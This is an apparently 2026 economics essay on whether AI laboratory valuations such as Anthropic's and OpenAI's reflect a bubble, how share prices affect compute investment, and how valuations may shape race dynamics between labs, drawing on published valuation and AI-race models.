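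Margins are just as uncertain. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth, which suggests that competition is already having an effect. The company has also committed to spending about $895 billion, or 13 times its annualised revenue, mostly on computing capacity. *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, by the economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026), gives these commitments as a major reason why a $2 trillion valuation would be hard to justify. If Anthropic has to issue shares to pay for them, the required growth is higher than in the table. An investor who expects fast growth and high margins can still justify a valuation of $1.5 trillion without counting on resale, so the price alone is not evidence of a speculative premium.

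### Why doubt about growth raises a price

The calculation above treats growth as a single number. Pastor and Veronesi (2004) showed in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* that this overstates the growth investors must expect, because uncertainty about growth makes a share more valuable.

Take a share that will pay a dividend of $1 next year, and suppose the dividend then grows at a rate g forever. To investors who require a return of r, it is worth 1/(r − g). Let r be 10%, and let all investors agree on the odds:

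| Growth rate | Value if growth is low | Value if growth is high | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% for certain | | | $16.67 |
| 2% or 6%, equally likely | $12.50 | $25.00 | $18.75 |
| 0% or 8%, equally likely | $10.00 | $50.00 | $30.00 |

Average growth is 4% in every row, but the share in the last row is worth 80% more than the share in the first, because growth of 8% instead of 4% adds $33 to the value, while growth of 0% instead of 4% subtracts less than $7. Nobody wants to short the share at $30, because everyone thinks it is worth that much. An outsider who worked backwards from $30 and ignored the uncertainty would conclude that investors expected growth of 6.7%.

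The same reasoning applies to Anthropic. In the middle case of the earlier table, a price of $1.5 trillion required growth of 28% a year, assuming that growth was certain. The price is also right if growth is equally likely to be 10% or 35% a year, an average of 22.5%. The company would be worth about $340 billion at 10% growth and $2.6 trillion at 35%.

Pastor and Veronesi's own example shows a larger effect. Suppose investors require a return of 20% a year and a share costs 50 times its dividend. If growth were certain, dividends would have to grow by 18% a year to justify that price. If growth could be anywhere in a range about 14 percentage points wide, an average of 13.06% is enough to justify it. This is because the top of the range is just below 20%, where the formula gives enormous values. More than 60% of the share's value comes from a 7% chance that dividends grow by over 19% a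 year forever, which no company could manage.

Pastor and Veronesi's full model avoids this problem by letting competitors arrive at a random time and wipe out the company's unusual profits. They worked out how much uncertainty would justify the Nasdaq's level on 10 March 2000, the day it peaked, and then how volatile prices would be if investors were that uncertain. The predicted volatility was close to what they observed. The published version, *Was there a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s?* (2006), also answers its title question with "not necessarily".

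Pastor and Veronesi object that Ofek and Richardson did not show that short-sale constraints could raise prices far enough, or explain why prices were so volatile. The first objection is fair, but the second is weaker because Scheinkman and Xiong's resale model also implies high volatility. Uncertainty cannot explain why Palm's shares cost more than 3Com's, since an owner of 3Com had the same uncertain claim on Palm. Pastor and Veronesi accept that some investors behaved irrationally, and argue only that the level of the whole market can be explained without irrationality.

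If they are right about AI, prices should fall relative to earnings as the uncertainty clears. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) makes this forecast. Miller's argument also implies that overpricing fades with time, but the two explanations predict different average returns for buyers. In the last row of the example, the $30 share becomes worth either $50 or $10, so buyers are not overpaying. Under Miller's conditions, buyers do overpay, and their returns should be poor. The poor average returns of new listings, and of shares about which analysts disagree, support Miller's explanation on this point. A single company's price cannot show which explanation is right, since a fall from $30 to $10 is compatible with both.

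Uncertainty about AI as a whole may also raise prices less than uncertainty about one company would. Investors can limit the risks specific to each company by spreading their money over many, but a disappointment about AI itself would hurt all of them at once. Investors may demand a higher return for bearing that risk, which would lower prices.

### High prices that justify themselves

In the explanations so far, a high price is a response to what investors expect. In *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2026), Caballero describes how it could also help to bring about what they expect. The model covers a whole economy, in which workers spend everything they earn and owners of capital save a larger share of their income as they grow richer. It works as follows:

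1. Investors become optimistic about AI.
2. The price of capital jumps above what it would cost to build, so its owners can profit by building more. (Economists call the ratio of the two Tobin's q.)
3. Investment rises, and the stock of capital starts to grow.
4. Once there is enough capital, companies use some of it for AI that does the work of people. More capital usually means a lower return on each unit, because there are too few workers to use it. AI supplies the missing labour, so the return holds up for much longer. Income also shifts from workers to owners.
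5. The owners save more. With more savings looking for investments, they accept a lower return.
6. The economy settles down with much more capital and lower interest rates. The price of capital returns to its normal ratio to building costs.

The fifth step makes the early optimism reasonable. Once the economy has settled, the return that owners require is

R = ρ / (1 + θ·W)

where ρ measures their impatience, W is their wealth and θ is the value they place on being wealthy for its own sake. Suppose that ρ is 8% and θ·W is 1, which makes R 4%. If wealth triples, R falls to 2%. An asset that pays $1 a year forever is then worth $50 instead of $25. Investors who foresee this will pay more for capital today, and the high price brings about the investment that makes the owners rich.

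Caballero calls this outcome rational because the investors' forecasts come true if everyone acts on them. It is fragile because pessimistic forecasts would come true as well. If investors lose confidence halfway through, even without bad news about the technology, the price of capital drops, building more stops being profitable and the existing capital wears out. The owners never become rich enough to accept low returns, so the high prices look like a mistake in hindsight.

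This fragility disappears if AI is productive enough, because the economy then ends up with a lot of capital whatever investors believe. If AI disappoints, the optimistic outcome is impossible. Large government deficits, costlier borrowing for AI companies or chips that quickly become obsolete can also rule it out, since each raises the return that new capital has to earn. The boom also depends on the cost of expanding quickly being moderate. If that cost is too low, new supply keeps the price of capital close to building costs, and if it is too high, investment responds too slowly.

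Caballero describes the paper as a "possibility argument" and does not claim that current prices fit it. Unlike the other explanations, the paper predicts that interest rates stay fairly high early in the boom and fall sharply only later. Today's high rates are compatible with the early stage but weak evidence for it, since rates can be high for many other reasons. All capital is alike in the model, so it could help explain why AI shares in general are expensive but not why investors pay more for one laboratory than another.

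### What statistical tests can detect

Several economists and statisticians have looked for bubbles in the pattern of prices, without estimating what companies are worth. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, studied twelve large technology and chip companies. In simplified form, their test estimates δ in

today's price = a constant + δ × yesterday's price + random change

If δ is 1, the price wanders with no tendency to speed up. If δ is greater than 1, rises tend to lead to larger rises, and statisticians call the price explosive. Sarkar and Wells repeated the estimate as each day's price came in. They dated the start of an episode to the day the test statistic rose above a threshold, provided it stayed there for at least two months.

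| Company or index | Explosive episode |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | From October 2025, still going on when the data ended in 2026 |
| TSMC | From September 2025, still going on |
| Micron | From October 2025, still going on |
| Nvidia | From about the end of 2023 until August or September 2024 |
| Microsoft, Apple and Amazon | No lasting episode |
| Nasdaq index, 2020–2026 | None |
| Nasdaq index, 1990s boom | April 1995 to September 2000 |

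The contrast between the two Nasdaq results suggests that explosive prices are less widespread now than in the dot-com boom. The results for single companies are less certain. A share with no explosive tendency has about a one in ten chance of exceeding the threshold at a given date, so one false alarm among twelve companies would be unsurprising. Sarkar and Wells could rule out a δ of 1 with 95% confidence only for Micron. The results also depend heavily on the choice of test, as theirs flags six of the twelve companies between 2022 and 2026, while an older version that assumes constant volatility flags eleven.

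A price can grow explosively without being too high. Sarkar and Wells themselves link Micron's rise to a shortage of the memory chips that AI needs, and a shortage can make profits grow explosively too. Anthropic's valuation would probably have looked explosive between February and November, even though it stayed at 20 to 22 times revenue. Testing that ratio instead of the price would be more informative, and Wang and Chen (2026) recommend this in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*.

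Wang and Chen reviewed existing evidence on each layer of the industry but ran no tests. They found that prices were best supported at chip companies with large profits. They saw more signs of a bubble in private AI laboratories, applications with thin profits and speculative data centres. Their review dates from May, before Anthropic published its accounts, so their verdict on laboratories rested partly on how little financial information was public.

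They propose combining several methods, each with its own weakness. One is to compare a company's price with an estimate of its fundamental value, but estimates for Anthropic differ so much that this mostly reproduces the original disagreement. Another is to check whether AI revenue covers running costs, the wear on equipment and a fair return on the money invested. If investors require 10% a year, chips that cost $100 have to earn $30 a year above running costs if they last five years, but $43 if they last three. Nobody yet knows how long the current chips will stay useful.

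None of these methods can show why a price is high. Prices can rise in the same way whether optimists are buying while pessimists stay out of the market, investors agree that growth is uncertain, or a boom is sustaining itself. Wang and Chen cite research showing that steep rises in an industry's share prices make a crash more likely, although such rises do not predict poor returns on average. A test for explosive prices may therefore be a useful warning even though it cannot identify the cause.

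### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations differ most clearly about what happens when the supply of shares or the cost of short selling changes and nothing else does.

| Observation | Earnings | Uncertainty | Self-fulfilling investment | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More shares become free to trade | Little change | Little change | Little change, unless confidence breaks | Price falls |
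| Short selling becomes cheaper | Little change | Little change | Little change, unless confidence breaks | Price falls if the cost had kept pessimists out |
| Several quarters of results match forecasts | Price follows profits | Price falls relative to profits and becomes less volatile | Investment stays high and interest rates eventually fall | Price falls relative to profits as opinions converge |
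| Average returns for buyers of many such shares | Normal | Normal | Normal if the boom lasts | Poor |

Uncertainty and disagreement imply much the same thing in the third row, so waiting for more results will not be enough to tell them apart. The first row is more useful, and it can be tested as Anthropic's lock-ups expire. The largest release of shares comes shortly after the company reports its results for 2026, so its effect will be hard to separate from that of the news. The four smaller releases between 15 December and 2 February are better tests. If disagreement supports the price, Anthropic's shares should fall relative to those of companies such as Alphabet and Nvidia around those dates, or earlier if traders anticipate the sales. If all AI shares fall together, a general loss of confidence is the more likely explanation. A fall in Anthropic's shares alone would still be ambiguous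 if insiders sold unusually heavily, because they may know something that other investors do not.

Cheaper short selling would be better evidence, because it lets pessimists bet against the company without revealing what insiders think. If the borrowing cost implied by option prices drops over the coming months and Anthropic's share price falls relative to those of similar companies, that cost was probably keeping the price up.

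More than one explanation may be right, since the uncertainty that makes a share valuable even to investors who agree also gives investors something to disagree about. The price's response to a larger float would show only how much of the price depends on disagreement. If Anthropic's float quadruples by the spring and its shares still trade at about 20 times revenue, with growth no faster than now and no rush of new buyers, disagreement probably accounted for little of the price.

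## Do high share prices make companies invest more?

High share prices lead companies to invest more, but usually not much more. The effect is largest in companies that cannot pay for their plans without selling shares. That description fits OpenAI well, fits Anthropic less well than it did a year ago, and hardly fits Google at all. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary companies between the 1960s and the early 2000s, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect in AI than to its size.

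### Why an overpriced share is cheap finance

Suppose a company's managers know that its shares are worth $100 each, but investors are paying $140. Each new share the company sells at that price brings in $40 more than it is worth, and the existing owners gain the difference. Gilchrist, Himmelberg and Huberman (2005), in *Do Stock Price Bubbles Influence Corporate Investment?*, point out that pessimists have to borrow shares to bet against the company, whereas the company can create new shares to sell. Like a monopolist, it will stop selling before the price falls to $100, because each extra share has to go to a less optimistic buyer, which lowers the price of all the new shares.

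This alone is no reason to build anything, since the company could leave the money in the bank. Gilchrist and colleagues assume that investors agree about the value of cash and disagree only about the business. A company that keeps its proceeds as cash then has nothing more to sell at an inflated price, whereas one that builds a factory has a larger business for optimists to overvalue. In the model, a new investment is worthwhile if its yearly profit, as a fraction of its cost, is at least

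(1 + r) / (1 + n·(B − 1)) − (1 − δ)

Here r is the return that investors normally require, δ is the fraction of its value that equipment loses each year, B is the share price divided by its fundamental value in the managers' eyes, and n is the fraction of the company sold to new shareholders. With r at 10%, the formula gives these minimum profits:

| Overpricing | Fraction of the company sold | Equipment loses 10% a year | Equipment loses 25% a year |
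|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| 40% | 7% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| 40% | 14% | 14.2% | 29.2% |

The third column reproduces Gilchrist and colleagues' example, and the last applies the formula to equipment that ages faster, as AI chips may. Selling overpriced shares makes capital cheaper but doesn't change how fast equipment wears out, so the hurdle falls by a smaller percentage for chips than for buildings.

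A high share price also has little effect on investment if the company sells few shares. Gilchrist and colleagues note that Amazon and Yahoo sold surprisingly small fractions of their shares during the dot-com boom. Anthropic sold about 8% of its fully diluted shares in its listing and private placement, which is close to the middle row. Nobody knows whether those shares were overpriced, by 40% or by any other amount.

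### Why a manager might keep the money

*When Does the Market Matter?* (Baker, Stein and Wurgler, 2003) uses a model in which the gain from selling an overpriced share is the same whatever the company does with the money. In the model, managers who care about long-run value sell as many shares as they can. Overpricing doesn't increase investment, because these managers carry out only the projects that would be worthwhile if the shares were fairly priced, and they save the rest of the money or use it to reduce debt.

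Underpriced shares reduce investment, but only in companies short of money. Suppose a project costs $100 million and the company can pay for it only by selling shares at two-thirds of their worth. Its owners must give up shares worth $150 million, so they will skip the project unless it is worth more than that. In this model, optimistic investors remove an obstacle to projects that managers already wanted. That could still matter a great deal in AI, where some managers want to build on an enormous scale.

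The model assumes that investors let the company hold their money without spending it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that if investors expect the company to put the proceeds to a concrete use, overpricing can still lead to more investment. *Do Stock Prices Influence Corporate Decisions?* examined manufacturers outside the technology sector during the dot-com boom, which are a useful test because the internet had less to do with their own prospects. It found that those short of finance sold shares when prices seemed too high, invested the proceeds and also saved.

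High prices can also affect companies that sell no shares at all. Polk and Sapienza (2009), in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, call this catering: managers invest in whatever investors currently overvalue, because doing so raises the share price. In their model, the company keeps investing until the last dollar spent creates only 1/γ dollars of real value, where

γ = 1 + α·q / (q + p)

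Here α is the overpricing, q is the rate at which shareholders need to sell, and p is the rate at which the overpricing fades. Suppose shares are 40% overpriced and p is 0.5, so the overpricing lasts about two years on average. If shareholders typically sell after a year, q is 1 and the company will spend a dollar to create as little as 79 cents of value. If they hold for ten years, q is 0.1 and the dollar must create at least 94 cents. Catering therefore fits the resale models well, where many shareholders buy in order to sell.

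### How large is the effect?

The effect of share prices on investment is hard to measure because good news about a business raises both. Baker and colleagues note that several earlier studies found share prices explained little about investment beyond what profits already explained. Later studies look for factors that move share prices without changing a company's real opportunities.

Gilchrist and colleagues studied American companies from 1986 to 2000, using disagreement among analysts about each company's profits. They first removed the part of this disagreement that moved with the company's sales relative to its capital, a rough measure of how profitable new investment would be. When the remaining disagreement rose, the company's shares became more expensive, it sold more of them, and it invested more. Slightly less than half of the rise in investment could reflect better prospects.

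This disagreement explained 5.9% of the variation in companies' share sales but only 1.4% of the variation in their investment. Both figures probably understate its importance in a boom, because analysts tend to disagree less than investors do and the method leaves out anything that affects all companies in the same year. If optimism about AI raised every technology company's price and investment together, this test would miss it.

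Baker and colleagues ranked companies by how much they needed to sell shares, using an index that is higher for companies with low cash flow, small dividends, little cash and heavy debt. Their data cover 52,101 company-years between 1980 and 1999. For each increase of 1 in the ratio of a company's market value to the accounting value of its assets, yearly investment rose by 1.2% of assets in the fifth of companies least dependent on selling shares and by 3.3% in the most dependent fifth.

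Average investment was 8.2% of assets, and the valuation ratio had a standard deviation of 0.93. A rise of one standard deviation therefore went with extra investment equal to about a seventh of the average in the companies least dependent on selling shares, and over a third in the most dependent. These figures overstate the effect of overpricing, since part of any rise in valuation reflects better prospects. Baker and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at share returns over the following three years. Companies tended to invest more before poor returns, particularly if they depended on selling shares, as one would expect if they had invested while their shares were overpriced.

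Polk and Sapienza tested catering on American companies between 1963 and 2000. Their sign of overpricing was reported profits that were unusually high compared with the cash coming in, because shares in such companies tend to do badly later. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure was associated with investment about 7% above the average. The result held when they left out every company that had sold shares that year. It was stronger in companies that, like Anthropic, spent heavily on research and had shares that changed hands often. But confident managers may report generous profits and invest heavily even if share prices don't influence them, so the 7% figure could overstate the effect of overpricing.

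### What cheap money pays for

Frontier laboratories spend much of their money on research, so research spending is a better comparison for them than spending on factories and equipment. *Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) found that cash flow and share sales strongly affected research spending at young technology companies but not at mature ones. The effect was large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the American research boom of the 1990s. When investors stopped buying new technology shares in the early 2000s, young companies lost one of their main sources of research money, and research spending declined. This is the strongest evidence that share finance can matter for a whole industry, although investors may also have provided it because the companies' prospects had improved.

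Plentiful money also changes the kind of company that gets funded. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004. They compared start-ups funded in a fairly busy quarter (the 75th percentile for number of deals) with those funded in a quiet one (the 25th percentile). The chance of bankruptcy was 35% for the busy-quarter start-ups and 20% for the quiet-quarter ones. But among start-ups that later listed, those funded in the busy quarter were worth $54 million more at listing, against a median of $151 million. These companies also had more patents, and other patents cited theirs more often. So investors in a boom were taking larger risks, not just backing worse companies.

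Busy quarters might just be times when riskier ideas were available. To check this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amount that buyout funds, which buy established companies, had raised one to two years earlier. Pension funds and university endowments often set aside one sum for both buyouts and venture capital, so money can flow to start-ups for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas. The effect was larger when measured this way. The result could still be misleading if the conditions that attract money to buyout funds also encourage risky ideas two years later.

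*Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022) studied more than a million patents. It classed an industry as being in a bubble if its shares had at least doubled in two years, beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points, and gained more than 50% over five years. Companies in these industries gained about 30% more market value from a patent than usual, or 40–50% more when the researchers added up each company's patents for the year. Later profits did not justify the difference. The number of patents also rose by about 15%.

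Normally, a company's share price falls when its competitors innovate, because it is likely to lose sales to them. In bubbles, companies still lost sales this way, but their share prices didn't fall. Haddad and colleagues explain this by supposing that investors disagree about which company will win, and that the investors who own each company's shares are the ones who think it will win.

Two AI laboratories might compete for a market that will be worth $2 trillion to the winner and nothing to the loser. Half of investors give the first laboratory an 80% chance of winning, and the other half give the second the same chance. If each group sets the price of the laboratory it favours, each laboratory is valued at $1.6 trillion, for a total of $3.2 trillion. Both can then raise money as if they were likely to win, although everyone agrees that the market is worth only $2 trillion. This kind of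 disagreement would lead to more duplicated spending than optimism about a single laboratory would.

### How share sales become computing contracts

A laboratory doesn't have to spend the money it raises straight away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated in October that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The listing and private placement added about $117 billion, net of the roughly $2 billion that went to co-founders.

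On these figures, Anthropic looks like Baker and colleagues' overvalued company, which sells shares and saves the proceeds. But Anthropic has also signed enormous contracts for future computing capacity. A cloud company that agrees to build data centres for a laboratory has to believe that the laboratory will be able to pay years later. Cash in the bank makes that easier to believe, as does a high share price, which suggests that the laboratory could raise more. The cloud company can then use the contract to justify buying chips and constructing buildings, often with borrowed money. The laboratory pays as the capacity becomes available, partly from future revenue. A dollar raised from investors can therefore support several dollars of compute commitments.

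Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ widely:

| Reported by | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS, September 2026 | $518 billion | Computing power over the next decade |
| Hoffman and colleagues, October 2026 | $417 billion | Future leases of computing capacity and infrastructure |
| Mowshowitz, October 2026 | About $800 billion | Compute commitments |

The first two figures come from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) and *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). The smallest figure, $417 billion, covers only leases, so it is probably part of the total rather than a rival estimate of it. A lease gives the customer control of particular equipment or buildings, while other contracts promise a service, such as a certain amount of cloud computing. Company accounts list the two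 separately. If the $417 billion is part of Mowshowitz's $800 billion, Anthropic has about $380 billion of other computing contracts.

Adding the $518 billion to the leases gives $935 billion, which is more than both Mowshowitz's total and the $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spending on all purposes. The $518 billion and the leases therefore probably overlap, unless contracts changed between the reports. Anthropic's compute commitments most likely come to $800 billion or a little more, about half of them leases.

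PYMNTS reports that Anthropic must pay most of the $518 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. If the $800 billion also falls due over about ten years, payments would average $80 billion a year, compared with annualised revenue of $68 billion in the third quarter. The company's cash, including the money from the listing, would cover about three years of payments. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or further share sales.

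### Suppliers that buy shares in their customers

Sellers of computing power sometimes provide part of the money used to buy it. Of the seven companies in Anthropic's $26 billion private placement, Nvidia and AMD design AI chips, Broadcom helps other companies design theirs, TSMC manufactures chips, Micron makes memory, and Google and Microsoft rent out computing power. Google also designs its own chips and trains models that compete with Anthropic's.

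Suppose a chip company buys $1 billion of a laboratory's shares, and the laboratory uses the money to order $1 billion of extra chips that cost $500 million to make. The chip company has its $1 billion back and has spent only $500 million, so it breaks even if the shares turn out to be worth half of what it paid. Ordinary investors lack this advantage. Suppliers also have a lot of money, which helps because a company worth over a trillion dollars can run out of optimistic investors.

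The supplier has this advantage only if its investment leads to additional chip sales. The investment brings no extra profit from chip sales if the laboratory would have bought the chips anyway or buys them from a competitor, or if chips are so scarce that the supplier could have sold them to someone else. In a shortage, the supplier's reason for investing is more likely to be that it wants a long-term customer or expects the shares to rise.

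The loop can make demand look stronger than it is. In the example, the chip company reports $1 billion of extra revenue even though AI users have paid nothing. If investors respond by raising its share price, it can more easily afford to invest in another customer. However, suppliers cannot support Anthropic's plans this way for long. The private placement supplied more than a fifth of the money from the listing, but only about 3% of $800 billion.

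### Which laboratories depend on selling shares?

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources of money | Customers and share sales | Share sales and customers | Alphabet's profits and borrowing |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter of 2026 | Profit | Loss larger than its revenue | Part of a profitable parent company |
| How it obtains computing power | Mostly rents it | More often buys chips and servers | Uses its parent's chips and data centres |
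| Dependence on selling shares | Moderate | High | Low |

OpenAI fits Baker and colleagues' description of a dependent company. Excluding share-based pay, its third-quarter costs were about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, so outside money covered more than half of them. At the third-quarter rate of loss, the $122 billion it raised in March would last less than three years. EconoTimes reports that buying equipment directly burdens OpenAI more than renting burdens Anthropic, and that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier.

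Anthropic could run its present business for a long time without selling another share, but it has made commitments on the assumption that its business will be much larger. Both companies also rely on their share prices to pay staff, because part of that pay is in shares. This is equivalent to selling shares to employees and using the money for wages. If the share price halved, the company would have to give employees twice as many shares to pay them the same amount.

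Alphabet can pay for data centres with profits from its advertising business, or by selling bonds, which its profits make safe. The findings about dependent companies hardly apply to it, though catering might. Its spending is still partly tied to the laboratories' valuations, because Google rents computing power to other companies and owns a large stake in Anthropic. It therefore has reason to build more when its customers can easily raise money from investors.

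### How much would they have spent anyway?

If Anthropic had sold the same number of shares in November at a price one-third lower, it would have raised about $39 billion less, which is about 5% of $800 billion. Alternatively, it could have raised the full amount by selling about 12% of the company instead of 8%. Neither would have forced it to abandon its plans. Anthropic was short of computing capacity in the third quarter, so it had customers willing to pay for more. Even at the lower share price, it would probably have bought most of the capacity it needs for the next year or two, but suppliers might have been less willing to sign the longest contracts.

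OpenAI's spending depends more on its valuation, but it could still raise money at a lower price. If its next funding round valued it a third lower, OpenAI could keep spending at the same rate by selling 50% more shares. Its owners might well think the computing power was worth giving up a larger stake if they expect AI to transform the economy. A lower price would most affect new laboratories with no products, because they depend on investors for all their money.

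The laboratories' share sales also directly fund only a small part of the industry's construction. Caballero cites an estimate that planned American data centres could cost $8.2 trillion between 2026 and 2032, including power supplies and equipment. That is about $1.2 trillion a year, or 2.8% of national output, a larger share than the United States spent on railways when it was building them. Anthropic's May round, its listing and OpenAI's March round raised about $300 billion in total, roughly a quarter of an average year's spending. The laboratories' contracts support much more construction, so their valuations could have a larger indirect effect.

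A reasonable guess is that if share prices had been a third lower, laboratories that depend on selling shares would have spent 10–30% less on computing, and companies like Alphabet well under 10% less. Evidence from ordinary companies roughly supports these figures. Among those most dependent on selling shares, a typical change in valuation went with a difference in investment of up to about a third, though part of that difference reflected better prospects rather than the valuation itself. OpenAI is probably near the top of the range and Anthropic near the bottom. The guess could be too low if suppliers treat a high share price as security for long contracts, because even a modest fall might then make them refuse the contracts altogether.

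## Do optimistic prices push AI laboratories to race?

A high valuation raises both the gain from winning the race and the loss from a disaster, so it does not by itself make carelessness profitable. Optimistic prices are more likely to cause racing if owners expect to sell their shares before the danger becomes apparent, if they underestimate the danger, or if abundant funding brings more laboratories into the race. High prices can also improve safety by helping a company fund safety work that a poorer one would skip. Almost all the evidence comes from economic models, so it shows more about which assumptions matter than about how large the effects are.

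A laboratory is racing to the extent that it is willing to give up caution to be first. Buying more computing power does not by itself show that it is racing, because it can use the extra capacity to serve customers or test its models.

### The original model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by being slightly less careful, but if µ is large, cutting corners hardly helps.

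A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". A rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster when e is 1, and as good as its own success when e is 0.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it. But if there are n teams, it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

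s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e·n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by being careless.

The model has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
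|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information about capability makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. More teams usually make the race more dangerous too, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. More teams then make it more likely that the winner is a strong team that had no need to take risks.

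Doubling the value of every outcome in this model does not change how careful the teams are. Raising only the winner's reward makes them less careful, because it raises e. For example, if winning is worth 1 and losing to a rival is worth 0.5, e is 0.5. If the value of winning doubles and the value of losing stays the same, e rises to 0.75. General optimism about AI therefore does not make these teams less careful, but a belief that the winner will take nearly everything does.

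### How much better is winning than losing?

Gan (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers three laboratories from the point at which AI automates machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Faster research improves its chance of winning but leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe, and a disaster at any laboratory destroys all three.

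| Winner's value compared with a loser's | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8% | 49% |
| 4 times | 50% | 75% |
| 10 times | 95% | 81% |

If optimism doubled the value of winners and losers alike, the laboratories would behave exactly as before.

In the model, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the total hazard (roughly the chance of disaster, when that chance is small) by at least

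N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the winner's extra reward as a share of the industry's total value. With Gan's middle set of numbers, this comes to about 8.3 percentage points. If one rule set the same pace for all three laboratories, they would together accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percentage points, because none would fall behind a rival.

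Gan took the 75% chance of disaster from a published scenario and chose κ so that the laboratories would spend half of their computing power on capability research. The middle row of the table is therefore an assumption, so the results are the differences between the rows, not forecasts. Competition for the prize matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of disaster, most of the extra risk comes, on average, from each laboratory ignoring the danger it creates for the others.

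### Does the size of the prize matter?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, explain why the size of the potential profits often doesn't affect whether a company keeps developing its technology. In their model, a company that expects its rival not to advance will continue as long as the percentage gain in its profits exceeds the risk of losing them all. If another month of development would permanently raise profits by 3%, continuing is worthwhile at a 2% chance of ending them but not at a 4% chance, whether the profits are $1 billion or $100 billion.

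The size of the prize does matter if a disaster would also destroy something that does not grow with the prize, such as the lives of the people who run the company. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, sets the loss from a catastrophe at 1 and the value of winning at π (a different quantity from Gan's). For N equally matched competitors, the incentive to loosen restrictions is

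α·(N − 1)·π / [N·(N + π)]

where α measures how decisive a technological advantage is. Competitors can settle on a level of risk only if this incentive is no greater than the percentage by which a 1% loosening would reduce everyone's chance of survival.

| Value of winning, compared with the loss from a catastrophe | Incentive with two rivals | With three rivals | With five rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
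| 0.1 | 0.02α | 0.02α | 0.02α |
| 1 | 0.17α | 0.17α | 0.13α |
| 10 | 0.42α | 0.51α | 0.53α |
| 100 | 0.49α | 0.65α | 0.76α |

A tenfold increase in a small prize multiplies the incentive several times, but with two rivals, the same increase in an already large prize raises the incentive by less than a fifth. People who mainly want to survive will therefore take more risks as valuations rise. A company that counts only its own profits is near the bottom of the table, where a higher valuation changes little.

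The table also helps explain a disagreement in the literature. Polborn argues that a race is most dangerous with two rivals, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find that danger usually increases with the number of teams. Polborn's formula makes two rivals the worst case only when the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe.

In this model, the competitor that values winning most sets the risk for everyone. The risk of catastrophe depends on the least restrained technology, so a company that is more cautious than its rivals falls behind without making the world safer. One laboratory with unusually ambitious backers could therefore make the others less careful. The most reckless outcome is also always an equilibrium, because no company gains from being the only cautious one.

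### What rivals know about each other

Later researchers have qualified the finding that information is dangerous. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) points out that a competitor that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk, while one that overestimates its rival may push too hard. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where participants chose between safe and unsafe development, those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their position in the race mattered more than the level of risk or their general attitude to risk. The experiment is a very simplified race between individuals, so it is weak evidence about companies with boards and safety staff.

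Knowing a rival's strength can make a laboratory nervous, but knowing that the rival has stopped can make it safe to stop too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers fit the case in Fudenberg and Koh's model where the danger is high enough that each company wants to stop if the other does. In that case, the companies stop at a definite point if they see each other's decisions immediately, but both may keep racing until a disaster happens if news of a stop travels slowly.

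### Adding a share price

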